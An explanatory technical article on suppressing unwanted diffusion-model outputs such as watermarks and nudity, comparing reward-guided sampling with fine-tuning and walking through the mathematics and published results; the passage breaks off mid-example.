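# Suppressing unwanted outputs of diffusion models: reward guidance during sampling compared with fine-tuning

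## How diffusion models make images and what suppressing an output means

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2, which helped make text-to-image generation popular in 2022, both work this way. A diffusion model learns from a large collection of images and can reproduce unwanted content from them. For example, a model trained on stock photographs of churches sometimes adds watermarks to its images, and a text-to-image model sometimes produces nudity that the user didn't request.

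An operator who wants to stop these outputs could clean the training data and retrain the model, but Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023), in *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, put the computing cost of retraining a large model at up to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Reward guidance and fine-tuning are cheaper. Reward guidance leaves the model unchanged and steers each image away from the unwanted content during generation. Fine-tuning trains the existing model further, changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) so that the unwanted content appears less often.

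### From noise to image

Training runs in the opposite direction from generation. It starts with a real image x_0 and mixes in Gaussian noise ε, which is an independent random number for every pixel value. After t steps of mixing, the noisy image is

x_t = √α_t · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Here α_t is the share of signal variance left in the image. It falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. In Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, the work that brought diffusion models up to the image quality of rival generators, there are 1,000 steps, and α_t ends at about 0.00004. Practically nothing of the picture survives. (Notation varies between papers: Ho and colleagues write ᾱ_t for this quantity, and some later authors use α_t for its square root.)

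The network inside a diffusion model, called the denoiser, takes a noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise ε. To train it, a program picks a random image, a random step and random noise, and combines them using the formula above. Training then adjusts the denoiser's weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise that was added. The formula gives x_t directly for any t, so the program doesn't need to add noise one step at a time.

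Generation belongs to the sampler, the procedure that calls the denoiser repeatedly. It starts from pure noise and works down through the steps. In the version of Ho and colleagues, one step is

x_{t−1} = √(α_{t−1}/α_t) · [x_t − β_t/√(1 − α_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)] + σ_t · z

where ε_θ(x_t, t) is the predicted noise, β_t = 1 − α_t/α_{t−1} is the small amount of noise that step t contributes in the noising direction, and z is fresh random noise with scale σ_t. In words, the sampler subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise, rescales what remains, and adds back a little new randomness. Later samplers leave out the new randomness and skip most of the steps, so a modern system typically makes an image in a few dozen. Each step is a chance to change course before the image exists, which a generator that works in a single pass does not offer.

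The predicted noise has a second meaning, and reward guidance depends on it. Let p_t be the probability density of noisy images at step t. The gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log p_t(x_t), is the score: a direction in the space of images, with one component per pixel value, along which density rises fastest. For a well-trained denoiser,

∇ log p_t(x_t) ≈ −ε_θ(x_t, t) / √(1 − α_t)

The minus sign is there because noise moves an image away from the region where plausible images lie, so the way back is opposite to the noise. The score is useful in practice because its logarithm turns products into sums. Multiplying the model's distribution by another function therefore adds one term to the score, and a reward model can supply that term as a gradient.

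The sampler can also ask, at any step, what the finished image would look like if the current noise prediction were right. Solving the mixing formula for x_0 gives the clean estimate:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √α_t

With an ideal denoiser, this is the average of all the clean images that could have produced x_t. Early in sampling, many images could have produced it, so their average is blurry. Errors in the predicted noise also matter most at that stage, because the formula multiplies them by √((1 − α_t)/α_t), which is about 10 when α_t is 0.01, 1 when α_t is 0.5, and about 0.1 when α_t is 0.99.

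The image therefore forms from coarse to fine, with the overall scene first and the texture last, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes. This makes it hard to choose when to intervene. Sakurai, Yan and Xu (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates*, check the clean estimates for prohibited content. They point out that at high noise levels the general content is already visible but fine detail is unreliable, and that the step at which unsafe content becomes visible varies by prompt. A check at a very early step has little information to use, and a check near the end comes when most of the composition is settled.

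Some newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, predict a "velocity" (a weighted combination of the clean image and the noise) instead of the noise itself. Lai and colleagues prove that, given the noise schedule, the noise, score, clean image and velocity can each be converted into any of the others by simple algebra. The formulas above apply after that conversion.

### Compressed images and text prompts

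Running a denoiser on every pixel of a large picture takes a lot of computation, so latent diffusion works on a much smaller array called a latent. An encoder network compresses the image into a latent, noising and denoising happen entirely on latents, and a decoder network turns the last latent back into a picture. In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, the latent for a 512 × 512 colour image contains 48 times fewer numbers than the image. The mathematics does not change, but x_t and the clean estimate now stand for latents. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs does not work on latents, so a method that uses a classifier partway through sampling must either run the decoder first or train a classifier on latents.

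Text enters through the denoiser, which receives an encoded form of the prompt, c, as an additional input. On its own this tends to produce images that follow the prompt only loosely. The standard cure comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they replace the condition with an empty token at random, often in about one case in ten, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with and without it. During sampling they run both predictions at each step and exaggerate the difference:

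ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − w · ε_θ(x_t, t)

With w = 0, this is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. A larger w pushes the image further from what the model would produce without a prompt.

Classifier-free guidance works because, by Bayes' rule, the difference between the score with the prompt and the score without it equals the gradient of log p(c | x_t), the log-probability that the prompt fits the image. Ho and Salimans call this an implicit classifier because there is no separate classifier. They caution that the difference between two imperfect noise predictions may not be the gradient of any real classifier, so the argument motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works. Stronger guidance also reduces variety because it concentrates the samples on the most typical images for the prompt. A negative prompt uses the same formula with a description of unwanted content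 in place of the empty token.

### Suppression as a change of distribution

Let p(x) be the distribution of finished images that the original model produces, and let r(x) be the probability that image x is acceptable. In practice a reward model, a trained network such as a binary classifier, estimates r. Yoon and colleagues define the goal of suppression as sampling from the target distribution

q(x) = p(x) · r(x) / Z

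where Z, the average of r over the model's images, only makes the probabilities add up to one. An image with r near 1 keeps its place, and an image with r near 0 almost vanishes.

In one of their test cases, they trained a diffusion model on handwritten digits and set out to remove sevens with a stroke through the stem, which made up 11.9% of its output. Suppose a reward model gives r = 0.05 to every crossed seven and r = 0.95 to every other digit. The crossed sevens then have a total weight of 0.119 × 0.05 = 0.00595, and the other digits have 0.881 × 0.95 = 0.837. Under ideal sampling from q, crossed sevens would make up 0.00595 / 0.843, or about 0.7%, of the output. Replacing r with r² would reduce that to about 0.04%.

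Each power of r divides the odds of an unwanted image by 0.95/0.05 = 19, whatever the odds were before, so the share of unwanted images that remains depends heavily on the starting rate. In another of their tests, 68.6% of generated images of a tench, a kind of fish, showed the face of the angler holding it. The same hypothetical reward model would reduce that share to about 10%, and squaring r would reduce it to 0.6%.

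In these examples, raising r to a higher power improves the output without a drawback because every acceptable image has the same r. Real reward models score some acceptable images with more confidence than others. If one scores 0.95 and another 0.60, weighting by r multiplies the probability of the first relative to the second by 1.6, weighting by r² by 2.5, and weighting by r⁴ by 6.3. The output shifts towards images that the reward model scores with high confidence, even though the others are also acceptable.

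Suppression also differs here from the more common aim of making good images better. Yoon and colleagues state that their method does not try to improve acceptable images. The formula does not require it to, because if r is close to 1 for all acceptable images, their relative proportions stay nearly the same. A reward that ranks acceptable images, say by beauty or by how closely they match the prompt, is meant to change those proportions. Lai and colleagues write that kind of target as p(x | c) · exp(β · r(x, c)), where r is now a rating of any size and β sets how much it counts. Both targets multiply p by a weight, so the same tools serve both. But a method's success at raising ratings does not show that it can remove unwanted images.

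Because q(x) is a product that includes p(x), it is zero wherever p(x) is zero. Reweighting can therefore only select from images the model already produces, and enough of those must be acceptable. If 99% of the images for a prompt are unwanted, reweighting with the example's reward model still leaves about 84% unwanted.

### Two remedies and a filter

Reward guidance is meant to sample from the target distribution without changing the generator. Someone labels a set of images as acceptable or unwanted and trains a reward model on the labels. At each sampling step, the sampler adds a correction from the reward model to the predicted noise, and a guidance weight ω sets the size of the correction. Changing the policy means training a new reward model, which is small compared with the generator. Every image takes more computation to generate, because each step includes the correction. Guidance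 also only approximates the target distribution. Lai and colleagues show that adding a guidance gradient at each step does not, in general, produce samples from the reweighted distribution, even with a perfect denoiser and a perfect numerical solver.

Fine-tuning changes the generator's own distribution. The approach most comparable to reward guidance trains on preference data, which consists of pairs of images for the same prompt with one marked as preferred. Older methods first fit a reward model to the pairs and then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward, a procedure that Lai and colleagues call complex and often unstable. A newer method, Diffusion-DPO, trains the generator directly on the pairs with a loss that favours the preferred image. Other fine-tuning methods use no pairs and train the denoiser to stop responding to a named concept. In each case, the fine-tuned model runs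 as fast as it did before. However, Sakurai and colleagues note that an operator must repeat the training when the policy changes, and that removing one concept can damage unrelated ones.

The simplest alternative is to generate images as usual and filter out the bad ones, which in theory is hard to improve on. A filter that keeps each image with probability r(x) samples exactly from q, and in the crossed-sevens example it would keep 84% of the images. A strict cut-off at r = 0.5 would remove every crossed seven. Both results assume that the reward model is right.

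Yoon and colleagues tried filtering the tench images with a reward model trained on 20 labels. At a cut-off of 0.5, the filter kept 28.2% of the images, and 32.0% of those still showed a face. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 barely helped. The filter then kept 25.5% of the images, and 29.8% of those showed a face, so the reward model evidently gave high scores to many images it should have rejected. With guidance from the same reward model, 17.8% of images showed a face. A better classifier would narrow that gap, but a filter would still discard most images when most of the output is unwanted. The diffusion model has to generate about four images for each one the filter keeps, and a user who wants a picture immediately may get none.

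### How researchers measure success

The most direct way to measure how often a model produces unwanted images is to have people count them in a batch of its outputs. Yoon and colleagues did this themselves, using five batches of 500 or 1,000 images per setting. Their evaluation took thousands of labels, although tens of labels had been enough to train some of the reward models. Low rates are hard to measure precisely this way because so few unwanted images appear. Their best result on crossed sevens, 0.42%, amounts to about two images in a batch of 500.

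Larger studies use automatic detectors. The usual choice for nudity is NudeNet, an open-source detector that looks for exposed body parts. Its detection rate is the share of images in which it finds any. For content with no dedicated detector, studies can use a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. Sakurai and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer yes or no on whether a cartoon character or an artist's style was still recognisable in an image. Detectors and vision-language models both make errors, and they sometimes disagree about the same images.

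Two summary figures recur in the literature. Inappropriate probability is the share of generated images that one or more classifiers flag as inappropriate, usually across several kinds of content, such as nudity, violence and self-harm. Attack success rate is the share of prompts in an adversarial prompt set (a published collection of prompts chosen to draw unwanted images out of protected models) that still produce an unwanted image. This rate will be higher if a study generates several images per prompt and counts a success when any of them is unwanted than if it generates only one.

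A generator that returned a grey square for every prompt would score perfectly on all of these, so researchers also measure what happens to ordinary images. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares a set of generated images with a reference set. An image-recognition network turns every image into a list of 2,048 features, and the comparison uses only the mean μ and covariance Σ of those features in each set:

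FID = ‖μ_1 − μ_2‖² + Tr(Σ_1 + Σ_2 − 2(Σ_1Σ_2)^½)

A lower FID is better, and the value is zero when the generated and reference images have identical statistics. FID depends on the reference set and the number of images, so figures from different papers are seldom comparable. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, turns the image and the prompt into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, usually multiplied by 100. Higher is better, but the useful range is narrow. Undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 25.93 on everyday captions in tests by Sakurai and colleagues, and a drop of two points from there is already a visible decline.

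The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of detector. The table lists the common prompt sets and the NudeNet detection rates that Sakurai and colleagues measured for two versions of Stable Diffusion with no defence.

| Prompt set | What it tests | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | Unwanted images from prompts that nobody optimised as attacks | 9.7% | 5.9% |
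| Ring-A-Bell | Whether a concept stays removed when the attacker cannot see inside the model | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| UnlearnDiff (also UnlearnDiffAtk) | Whether a model still produces content that retraining was meant to erase | 57.0% | 28.1% |
| MMA-Diffusion | Whether prompts without explicit words still yield explicit images | 48.4% | 23.0% |
| P4D | Whether safety mechanisms have blind spots that a search can find | 72.8% | 44.8% |
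| COCO | Image quality and prompt match on captions of everyday photographs | FID and CLIP score | FID and CLIP score |

I2P's rate is far below the others, partly because of how its prompts were collected and probably also because many of them concern violence, hate or self-harm, which a nudity detector does not register. A method that lowers the I2P rate from 9.7% to 3% has reduced accidental nudity, but that is little evidence of whether it can resist someone who is trying to get around it. The four adversarial sets are the relevant test of that resistance.

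## Training a reward model from a small number of labels

Reward guidance requires an estimate of r(x), the probability that image x is acceptable. In 2023, Yoon and colleagues showed that a few minutes of labelling can be enough to train a network to estimate r(x). They tested this on five generators, from a small model of handwritten digits to Stable Diffusion 1.4, and compared several ways of using the same labels.

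### Labels and loss

The labeller sees a grid of generated images and clicks on those that contain the unwanted feature. Clicked images get the label y = 0, and all others get y = 1. The labeller doesn't have to rate images or outline regions, so the work is quick. In the Stable Diffusion test, 600 labels took no more than five minutes.

The researchers did all the labelling themselves, so they had to decide what counted as unwanted. A church image counted if it showed the Shutterstock logo in the centre or the company's web address at the bottom, but not if it showed only the faint white lines of the watermark. "Broken" bedrooms were the hardest to define. A misshapen bed, bent walls or an unrecognisable object made an image broken, but garbled text and objects that defied gravity did not. The researchers judged the results by the same rules, so the measured rates reflect how well the reward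 model learned their definitions, which other people might not share.

The network trains on a weighted form of cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes/no classifiers:

L(x, y) = −η · y · log r(x) − (1 − y) · log(1 − r(x))

The first term applies only to acceptable images and the second only to unwanted ones. (Yoon and colleagues write the weight η as α, which is unrelated to the α_t of the noise schedule.) They set η to 0.02 for the crossed sevens and to 0.1 for the other tasks. With η = 0.1, giving an unwanted image a score of 0.95 adds −log 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss, but giving an acceptable image a score of 0.05 adds only 0.3. The first mistake is more serious because an unwanted image that the reward model misses can reach the user, whereas an acceptable image with a low score only becomes rarer, and the generator can make many others.

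This weighting changes the meaning of the network's output. Suppose that a group of similar images is acceptable with true probability π. The score that minimises the expected loss for that group is

r = ηπ / (ηπ + 1 − π)

The loss deliberately lowers the reward model's scores by multiplying the odds that an image is acceptable by η. With η = 0.1, an image with an even chance of being acceptable gets a score of 0.09, one with a 90% chance gets 0.47, and one with a 99% chance gets 0.91. Training on equal numbers of unwanted and acceptable images lowers scores in the same way when unwanted images are rare in the diffusion model's real output.

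### An ensemble for rare unwanted images

In four of the five tasks, most of the generator's images were already acceptable, so a random sample contains very few unwanted images and makes an imbalanced training set. The table shows how much labelling each task took. The total for churches is an estimate based on the starting rate of 11.4%, at which finding 30 watermarked images means looking at about 260 images.

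| Unwanted feature | Images generated | Starting rate | Unwanted images used | Labels | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke through the stem | Handwritten sevens | 11.9% | 10 | about 100 | under 2 minutes |
| Watermark | Churches | 11.4% | 30 | about 260 | about 3 minutes |
| Human face | Tench | 68.6% | 30, over three rounds | 60 used in training | at most 3 minutes |
| "Broken" image | Bedrooms | 12.6% | 100 | about 900 | about 15 minutes |
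| Embedded text | "A photo of a human" | 23.7% | 100 | about 600 | at most 5 minutes |

To make the most of the scarce images, Yoon and colleagues trained five networks instead of one. Every network saw all the unwanted images, together with an equal number of acceptable images drawn at random, with replacement, from the labelled pool. The reward is the product of the five scores:

r(x) = r_1(x) · r_2(x) · r_3(x) · r_4(x) · r_5(x)

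One low score makes the product low. If four networks give an image 0.9 and the fifth gives it 0.05, the product is 0.03, compared with 0.59 if all five give 0.9. An unwanted image gets a high product only if all five networks score it highly, and they are less likely to make the same mistake because they were trained on different acceptable images.

The researchers compared this ensemble with two simpler reward models, a single member of the ensemble and a pooled model. The pooled model was one network trained on the same unwanted images plus all the acceptable images the five networks used between them. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the ensemble steers with five gradients added together. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers multiplied the guidance weight ω by five for the single and pooled models. The table gives the share of unwanted images that remained.

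| Task | No guidance | Single | Pooled | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed sevens | 11.9% | 1.30% | 0.98% | 0.60% |
| Church watermarks | 11.4% | 3.02% | 3.84% | 1.36% |
| Embedded text | 23.7% | 7.10% | 7.95% | 3.86% |
| Broken bedrooms | 12.6% | 8.68% | 8.48% | 4.56% |

The pooled model was trained on about five times as many acceptable images as the single model but was no better overall, and it did slightly worse on watermarks and embedded text. The ensemble used the same images as the pooled model and left 39% to 65% fewer unwanted images than it did, so the improvement came from how the ensemble used the labels. Backward guidance and recurrence, two additions to the sampler, further reduced the ensemble's rates of unwanted images to 0.4% to 1.4%.

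The difficulty of the feature mattered more than the number of labels. The ensemble reduced the rate of crossed sevens by a factor of 20 with ten unwanted examples, but reduced the rate of broken bedrooms by a factor of less than 3 with a hundred. A stroke through a seven always looks much the same, while a bedroom can be broken in many unrelated ways, and a hundred examples may include only a few of each kind.

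Multiplying five pessimistic scores could also suppress unusual but acceptable images. Yoon and colleagues saw no loss of variety when they looked through the output but did not measure variety, so their evidence on this side effect is much weaker than their evidence on suppression.

### Repeated rounds when most images are unwanted

Most of the tench images showed a face, so here the researchers labelled in rounds. They trained a reward model on 10 images with faces and 10 without, used it to guide the generator, and labelled 10 more of each kind from the guided output. They then trained the reward model on all the labels so far and repeated the guidance and labelling once.

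The first round reduced the share of images with a face from 68.6% to 17.8%, the second to 7.5%, and the third to 2.2%. For comparison, the researchers trained reward models on equal numbers of labels taken all at once from the unguided generator. With 20 images of each kind, 10.7% of images still had faces, and with 30 of each, 6.8% did. The labels in later rounds were more useful because they came from images that had got past the previous reward model, so the sample no longer included faces that model already suppressed.

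However, each round makes the next one slower. At a rate of 17.8%, a person has to look through about 56 images to find 10 faces, and at 7.5%, about 133. Yoon and colleagues did not use rounds for the other four tasks because they estimated that finding about 10 new unwanted images in a second round could mean looking at around 1,000. They also tried an ensemble on the tench images, with the roles of the two classes reversed, and found it ineffective.

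*Censored Sampling for Topology Design* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) later applied the method, with less success, to a diffusion model that designs load-bearing structures. Its reward models were often trained on fewer than 100 labels. The share of designs that violated their boundary conditions, for instance by failing to touch a support, fell from 48.3% to 31.3%. A second round of labelling brought it to 28.7%, a change smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The share of designs with loose, floating material rose slightly to 7.3% after the first round, then fell to 4.7% after the second. What counts as a boundary violation depends on each design's loads and supports, which probably makes violations harder to learn from a few dozen examples than a watermark that always looks the same.

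This problem did not arise in the 2023 tests because each covered a narrow range of images: one digit, one kind of building, one species of fish, one kind of room and one prompt. They do not show that a hundred labels would be enough for a text-to-image service that must handle any prompt.

### What pretraining contributes

Pretraining on millions of existing labels explains some of the success with few new ones. For churches, bedrooms and embedded text, Yoon and colleagues started from ResNet18, an image-recognition network trained on the ImageNet collection. They replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single score, then trained the whole network on their own labels. Such a network can already recognise edges, textures and objects, so it only has to learn from the new labels which of these matter.

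A reward model trained from scratch on the bedrooms failed. It fitted its training images but correctly classified only 70.6% of new unwanted images and 43.2% of new acceptable ones, an average of 57%, where guessing would give 50%. With guidance from this network, 15.7% of the generated bedrooms were broken, compared with 12.6% without guidance. The network also had a different design from the pretrained ResNet18 and learned from noisy images instead of clean ones, which may explain part of the failure. Networks trained from scratch on noisy images succeeded on the sevens and the tench, so pretraining seems to be necessary only for the more complicated features.

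The unwanted examples can come from outside the generator. Yoon and colleagues repeated the watermark test using 30 screenshots of watermarked churches from the Shutterstock website instead of generated images. With the ensemble and recurrence, 1.4% of the guided images had watermarks, compared with 0.76% when the examples came from the generator. The guidance weight was also lower with the screenshots, 1 instead of 2, which may account for some of the difference. Outside examples are most useful for rare content. If a generator produces something once in a thousand images, collecting 30 examples from its output would mean looking through about 30,000 images.

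These label counts are low compared with fine-tuning on the same kind of feedback. *HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with about 500 good-or-bad labels for some tasks, and reported that D3PO, an earlier method, needs 5,000 to 10,000. *HERO* had broader aims, though, including teaching the generator to count objects and place them correctly.

### Frozen models that need no new labels

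An operator can avoid labelling by using an existing network, chosen to suit the content, as the reward model without further training. For nudity, *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses the detector NudeNet, and the reward is the negative sum of its confidence in each exposed body part. For violence, which has no such detector, the paper uses CLIP and rewards images for being unlike a description of violence.

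Tan, Cai and Asif (2026), in *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models*, turned this into a general method that requires only a list of forbidden words or a question. The version based on CLIP compares the image with two lists. For nudity, the forbidden list has 17 words, such as "Nudity" and "Pornography", and the ordinary list has the 100 category names of a standard image collection, such as "apple" and "bed". If v is CLIP's vector for the image, u_1 to u_M are its vectors for the forbidden words, and b_1 to b_N are those for the ordinary words, the score is

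H = log[(1/M) · Σ exp(v·u_m / τ)] − log[(1/N) · Σ exp(v·b_n / τ)]

The products v·u_m and v·b_n measure how similar the image is to each word, and τ is a constant that CLIP learned in training, usually about 0.01. Dividing by such a small number magnifies differences, so a word whose similarity to the image is 0.05 higher counts about 150 times as much. The result depends almost entirely on the best match in each list, and a clear match with one forbidden word produces a high score even if the other 16 do not fit. Dividing by M and N prevents the longer list from having an advantage. The reward is r = 1/(1 + e^H), which is below one half whenever the forbidden list fits better.

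The other version uses InternVL2, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. It receives the image with the question "Does this image contain revealing nudity or sexual content?" and an instruction to answer in one word. The score is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers:

H = log p(Yes | image, question) − log p(No | image, question)

This number is continuous, so it has a gradient with respect to the image even though the answer is only yes or no.

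On Stable Diffusion 1.4, both versions greatly reduced nudity. On the P4D set of adversarial prompts, the attack success rate fell from 93.4% to 10.5% with the word list and 11.2% with the question. On the UnlearnDiff set, it fell from 67.6% to 21.8% with the word list and 7.8% with the question. The question worked better on UnlearnDiff, but it requires a much larger network, and generating an image took 10.3 seconds, compared with 6.7 with CLIP and 4.0 without guidance.

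The main gain is flexibility, because an operator can suppress another person's likeness by adding a name to the list, without collecting images or training anything. Tan and colleagues suppressed up to 18 celebrities at once while others stayed recognisable. But they measured this with a smaller CLIP model, which probably shares some errors with the CLIP model used for steering. An image that CLIP no longer matches to a celebrity might still look like that celebrity to a person. Na and colleagues had a similar problem with nudity because they used NudeNet both to guide the images and as the main test, and they added a separate classifier as a check.

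Results on one generator may not carry over to another. The word list hardly affected everyday images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, raising FID from 20.50 to 20.73, but it raised FID from 29.04 to 56.26 on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 25.60 to 35.28 on version 3.5. Tan and colleagues noticed fine, artificial texture in some of the steered images and suggested that guidance had pushed them off the generator's normal path. Their experiments do not separate the damage caused by the reward model from the damage caused by the way the sampler applies it.

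A larger network does not reliably make a better reward model. Across all four adversarial prompt sets, InternVL2 with 4 billion parameters let through more nudity than the version with 2 billion. On P4D, for example, the rates were 15.0% and 6.8% respectively. The smallest version, with 1 billion parameters, suppressed nudity well but roughly doubled FID compared with the others. An operator therefore has to test each candidate on the generator in question.

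A network can rank images correctly and still estimate r poorly. The target distribution multiplies p(x) by r(x), so the size of the score matters as well as the order. Na and colleagues demonstrated this with points in a plane, where they could calculate the right answer. The correct reward was exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance from the safest point. They replaced it with exp(−d⁴/2), which ranks the points in the same order. At a distance of 2, the correct reward is 0.14 and the distorted one is 0.0003. Standard guidance with the distorted reward pushed the samples too far and missed the target distribution. The same distortion is likely in practice, because a sum of detector confidences or a difference in CLIP similarity has no natural scale as a probability. The weighted loss of Yoon and colleagues also distorts r, but by a known factor that the operator chooses.

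Ready-made classifiers can also rank images wrongly. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three of them with human labels on 400 generated images. The safety checker supplied with Stable Diffusion agreed with people on 59.0% of the images, a research classifier called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and a commercial moderation service on 89.2%. Ordinary reward guidance could not use the commercial service, because such services return scores but no gradients. *SafetyPairs* (2025) found that vision-language models often gave the same answer for two nearly identical images, one safe and one unsafe under a written policy. Reward guidance needs a model that can tell such images apart, because it has to find the small change that makes an image acceptable.

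CLIP also captures the subject of a text better than what the text asserts about it. In *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) studied a CLIP score meant to detect danger in a simulated driving task by comparing the view with captions describing safe and dangerous situations. The score fell before collisions, but negating all the safe captions barely changed it, while using captions about unrelated scenes reversed the effect. The score mostly measured whether the view still looked like a car on a racetrack, which every original caption mentioned. Similarly, a word list for nudity could lower the reward of a beach or bedroom scene in which everyone is dressed, and adding an entry such as "no nudity" would not help.

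Defects like those in the bedrooms are the hardest case for a frozen model. *SalArt-VQA* (2026) tested 20 vision-language models on visible flaws in generated images. The strongest flagged 99.37% of the flawed images but answered all four questions about the flaw correctly for only 53.26% of them. Models that caught most flaws also tended to report flaws in clean images, and models that avoided false alarms did so largely by missing real flaws. A model asked about defects in general would also count the garbled text and impossible physics that Yoon and colleagues had chosen to accept. With 15 minutes of labelling, they trained the reward model on their own definition of a broken bedroom, which excluded those flaws.

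## Turning the reward model into a steering gradient

A reward model scores finished images, but steering the sampler requires a direction in which to change a still-noisy image at every step. Classifier guidance uses the gradient of the score with respect to the noisy image as this direction, and the sampler adds it to the denoiser's update.

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, made the method well known by using it to choose which of 1,000 object classes an image would show. They credit the idea to two earlier papers. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2015) showed that a classifier could steer an already trained diffusion model, and Song and colleagues, in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), restated the method in terms of the score. Suppression uses the same mathematics with two classes, acceptable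 and unwanted.

### From Bayes' rule to a changed noise prediction

Let r_t(x_t) be the probability that the finished image behind the noisy image x_t is acceptable. By Bayes' rule, the density of noisy images that come from acceptable ones is

p_t(x_t | acceptable) = p_t(x_t) · r_t(x_t) / Z

where Z is the overall share of acceptable images. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and Z disappears from the gradient because it does not depend on x_t:

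∇ log p_t(x_t | acceptable) = ∇ log p_t(x_t) + ∇ log r_t(x_t)

The denoiser already supplies the first term on the right, which is −ε_θ(x_t, t)/√(1 − α_t). Multiplying everything by −√(1 − α_t) gives a new noise prediction:

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t) − ω · √(1 − α_t) · ∇ log r_t(x_t)

Bayes' rule gives this formula with the guidance weight ω equal to 1. The sampler uses ε̂ in place of ε_θ and is otherwise unchanged. Because the formula contains log r_t, the guidance depends on relative changes in the probability. A change to the image that raises r_t from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as one that raises it from 0.5 to 1.

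Dhariwal and Nichol derive the correction differently for samplers that add fresh noise at each step. Each step draws x_{t−1} from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ_t². They multiply this Gaussian by the classifier's probability and approximate the logarithm of that probability as linear near μ, which is accurate when the steps are small. The result is another Gaussian with the same variance and mean μ + ω · σ_t² · g, where g is the classifier's gradient at μ. For small steps, this agrees with the changed noise prediction.

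Several gradients can be added in the same way. In tests by Yoon and colleagues, the tench generator already used one classifier gradient, with a weight of 0.5, to make the image a tench. They added another gradient to steer it away from human faces.

If ω = 1, r_t is exact and the denoiser is perfect, the corrected score is the score of the target distribution at every noise level, so a sampler with fine enough steps would draw from that distribution. Lai and colleagues warn that guidance does not in general sample from the target distribution, and their warning applies when any of these conditions fails. In practice r_t is never exact, and ω is often larger than 1.

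### Why the reward model needs noisy training images

The probability r_t(x_t) is an average of r over all the finished images that could have produced x_t, weighted by how likely each one is. At the start of sampling, x_t is almost pure noise, with little information about the finished image. For the church generator, r_t is then close to 88.6%, the overall share of images without a watermark, whatever the noise looks like, so the gradient is close to zero. The gradient grows once x_t contains enough of the picture for some changes to it to make a watermark more or less likely.

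A classifier trained only on clean photographs does not estimate this average. Yoon and colleagues found that guidance worked poorly when they applied such a classifier directly to noisy images. Ho and Salimans consider the need for a specially trained classifier a drawback of the approach, since existing ones generally can't be used.

To train the classifier, Song and colleagues took a labelled image, added a random amount of noise with the mixing formula, and kept the label, so each image could provide any number of noisy training examples. The classifier also received the noise level as an input, and its loss summed the cross-entropy over different noise levels. Dhariwal and Nichol built their classifier from the half of the denoiser's architecture that shrinks the image, and trained it with the same noise as the diffusion model. They also cropped the images at random to reduce overfitting.

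Yoon and colleagues used this kind of network for the crossed sevens and the tench. For the other three tasks, they started from a pretrained network. Ready-made classifiers for noisy images are uncommon, so they needed a way to use an ordinary classifier.

### Scoring the clean estimate

An ordinary classifier can score the clean estimate x̂_0, which contains no added noise. The changed noise prediction becomes

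ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t) − ω · √(1 − α_t) · ∇ log r(x̂_0(x_t))

The gradient is still with respect to x_t. Since x̂_0 depends on the predicted noise, computing the gradient requires backpropagating through the classifier and then the denoiser.

*RadAG* (Jeon and Kim, 2026) describes the main methods of this type. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) originally reconstructed images from incomplete or noisy measurements by comparing the clean estimate with those measurements. Later work replaced that comparison with a reward. Universal guidance, which Yoon and colleagues adapted, also improves the clean estimate directly and repeats each step. FreeDoM repeats guided steps only within a certain range of noise levels.

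All of them rely on the same approximation, which Na and colleagues write out for safety guidance:

log r_t(x_t) = log E[r(x_0) | x_t] ≈ log r(E[x_0 | x_t]) = log r(x̂_0)

Here E[· | x_t] is the average over the finished images that could have produced x_t. The correct expression is the average of those images' scores, but the approximation uses the score of their average image. The two are equal if r is linear over the possible images, and close if the images are all similar, as they are late in sampling. Early in sampling, the possible images differ widely, and a confident classifier's output jumps from near 0 to near 1 rather than changing linearly. Yoon and colleagues say that the method has no mathematical guarantee and cite its good results in practice.

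A classifier can often predict from an early clean estimate what the final image will show. Tan and colleagues tested CLIP and a vision-language model on the estimates for 100 prompts, and both gave clearly different average scores for safe and unsafe prompts early in sampling. In their example images of celebrities, the person was recognisable by step 10 of 50. These results do not show that the classifier's gradient has the right size.

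### A case with an exact answer

A small example shows how wrong the gradient can be. Suppose every "image" is a single number, either +1 (acceptable, 90% of the time) or −1 (unwanted, 10%). Half of the signal variance is left at step t, so α_t = 0.5 and x_t = 0.707 · x_0 + 0.707 · ε. The classifier r(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−10x)) is almost exactly 1 at +1 and 0 at −1, so it makes practically no mistakes on clean images.

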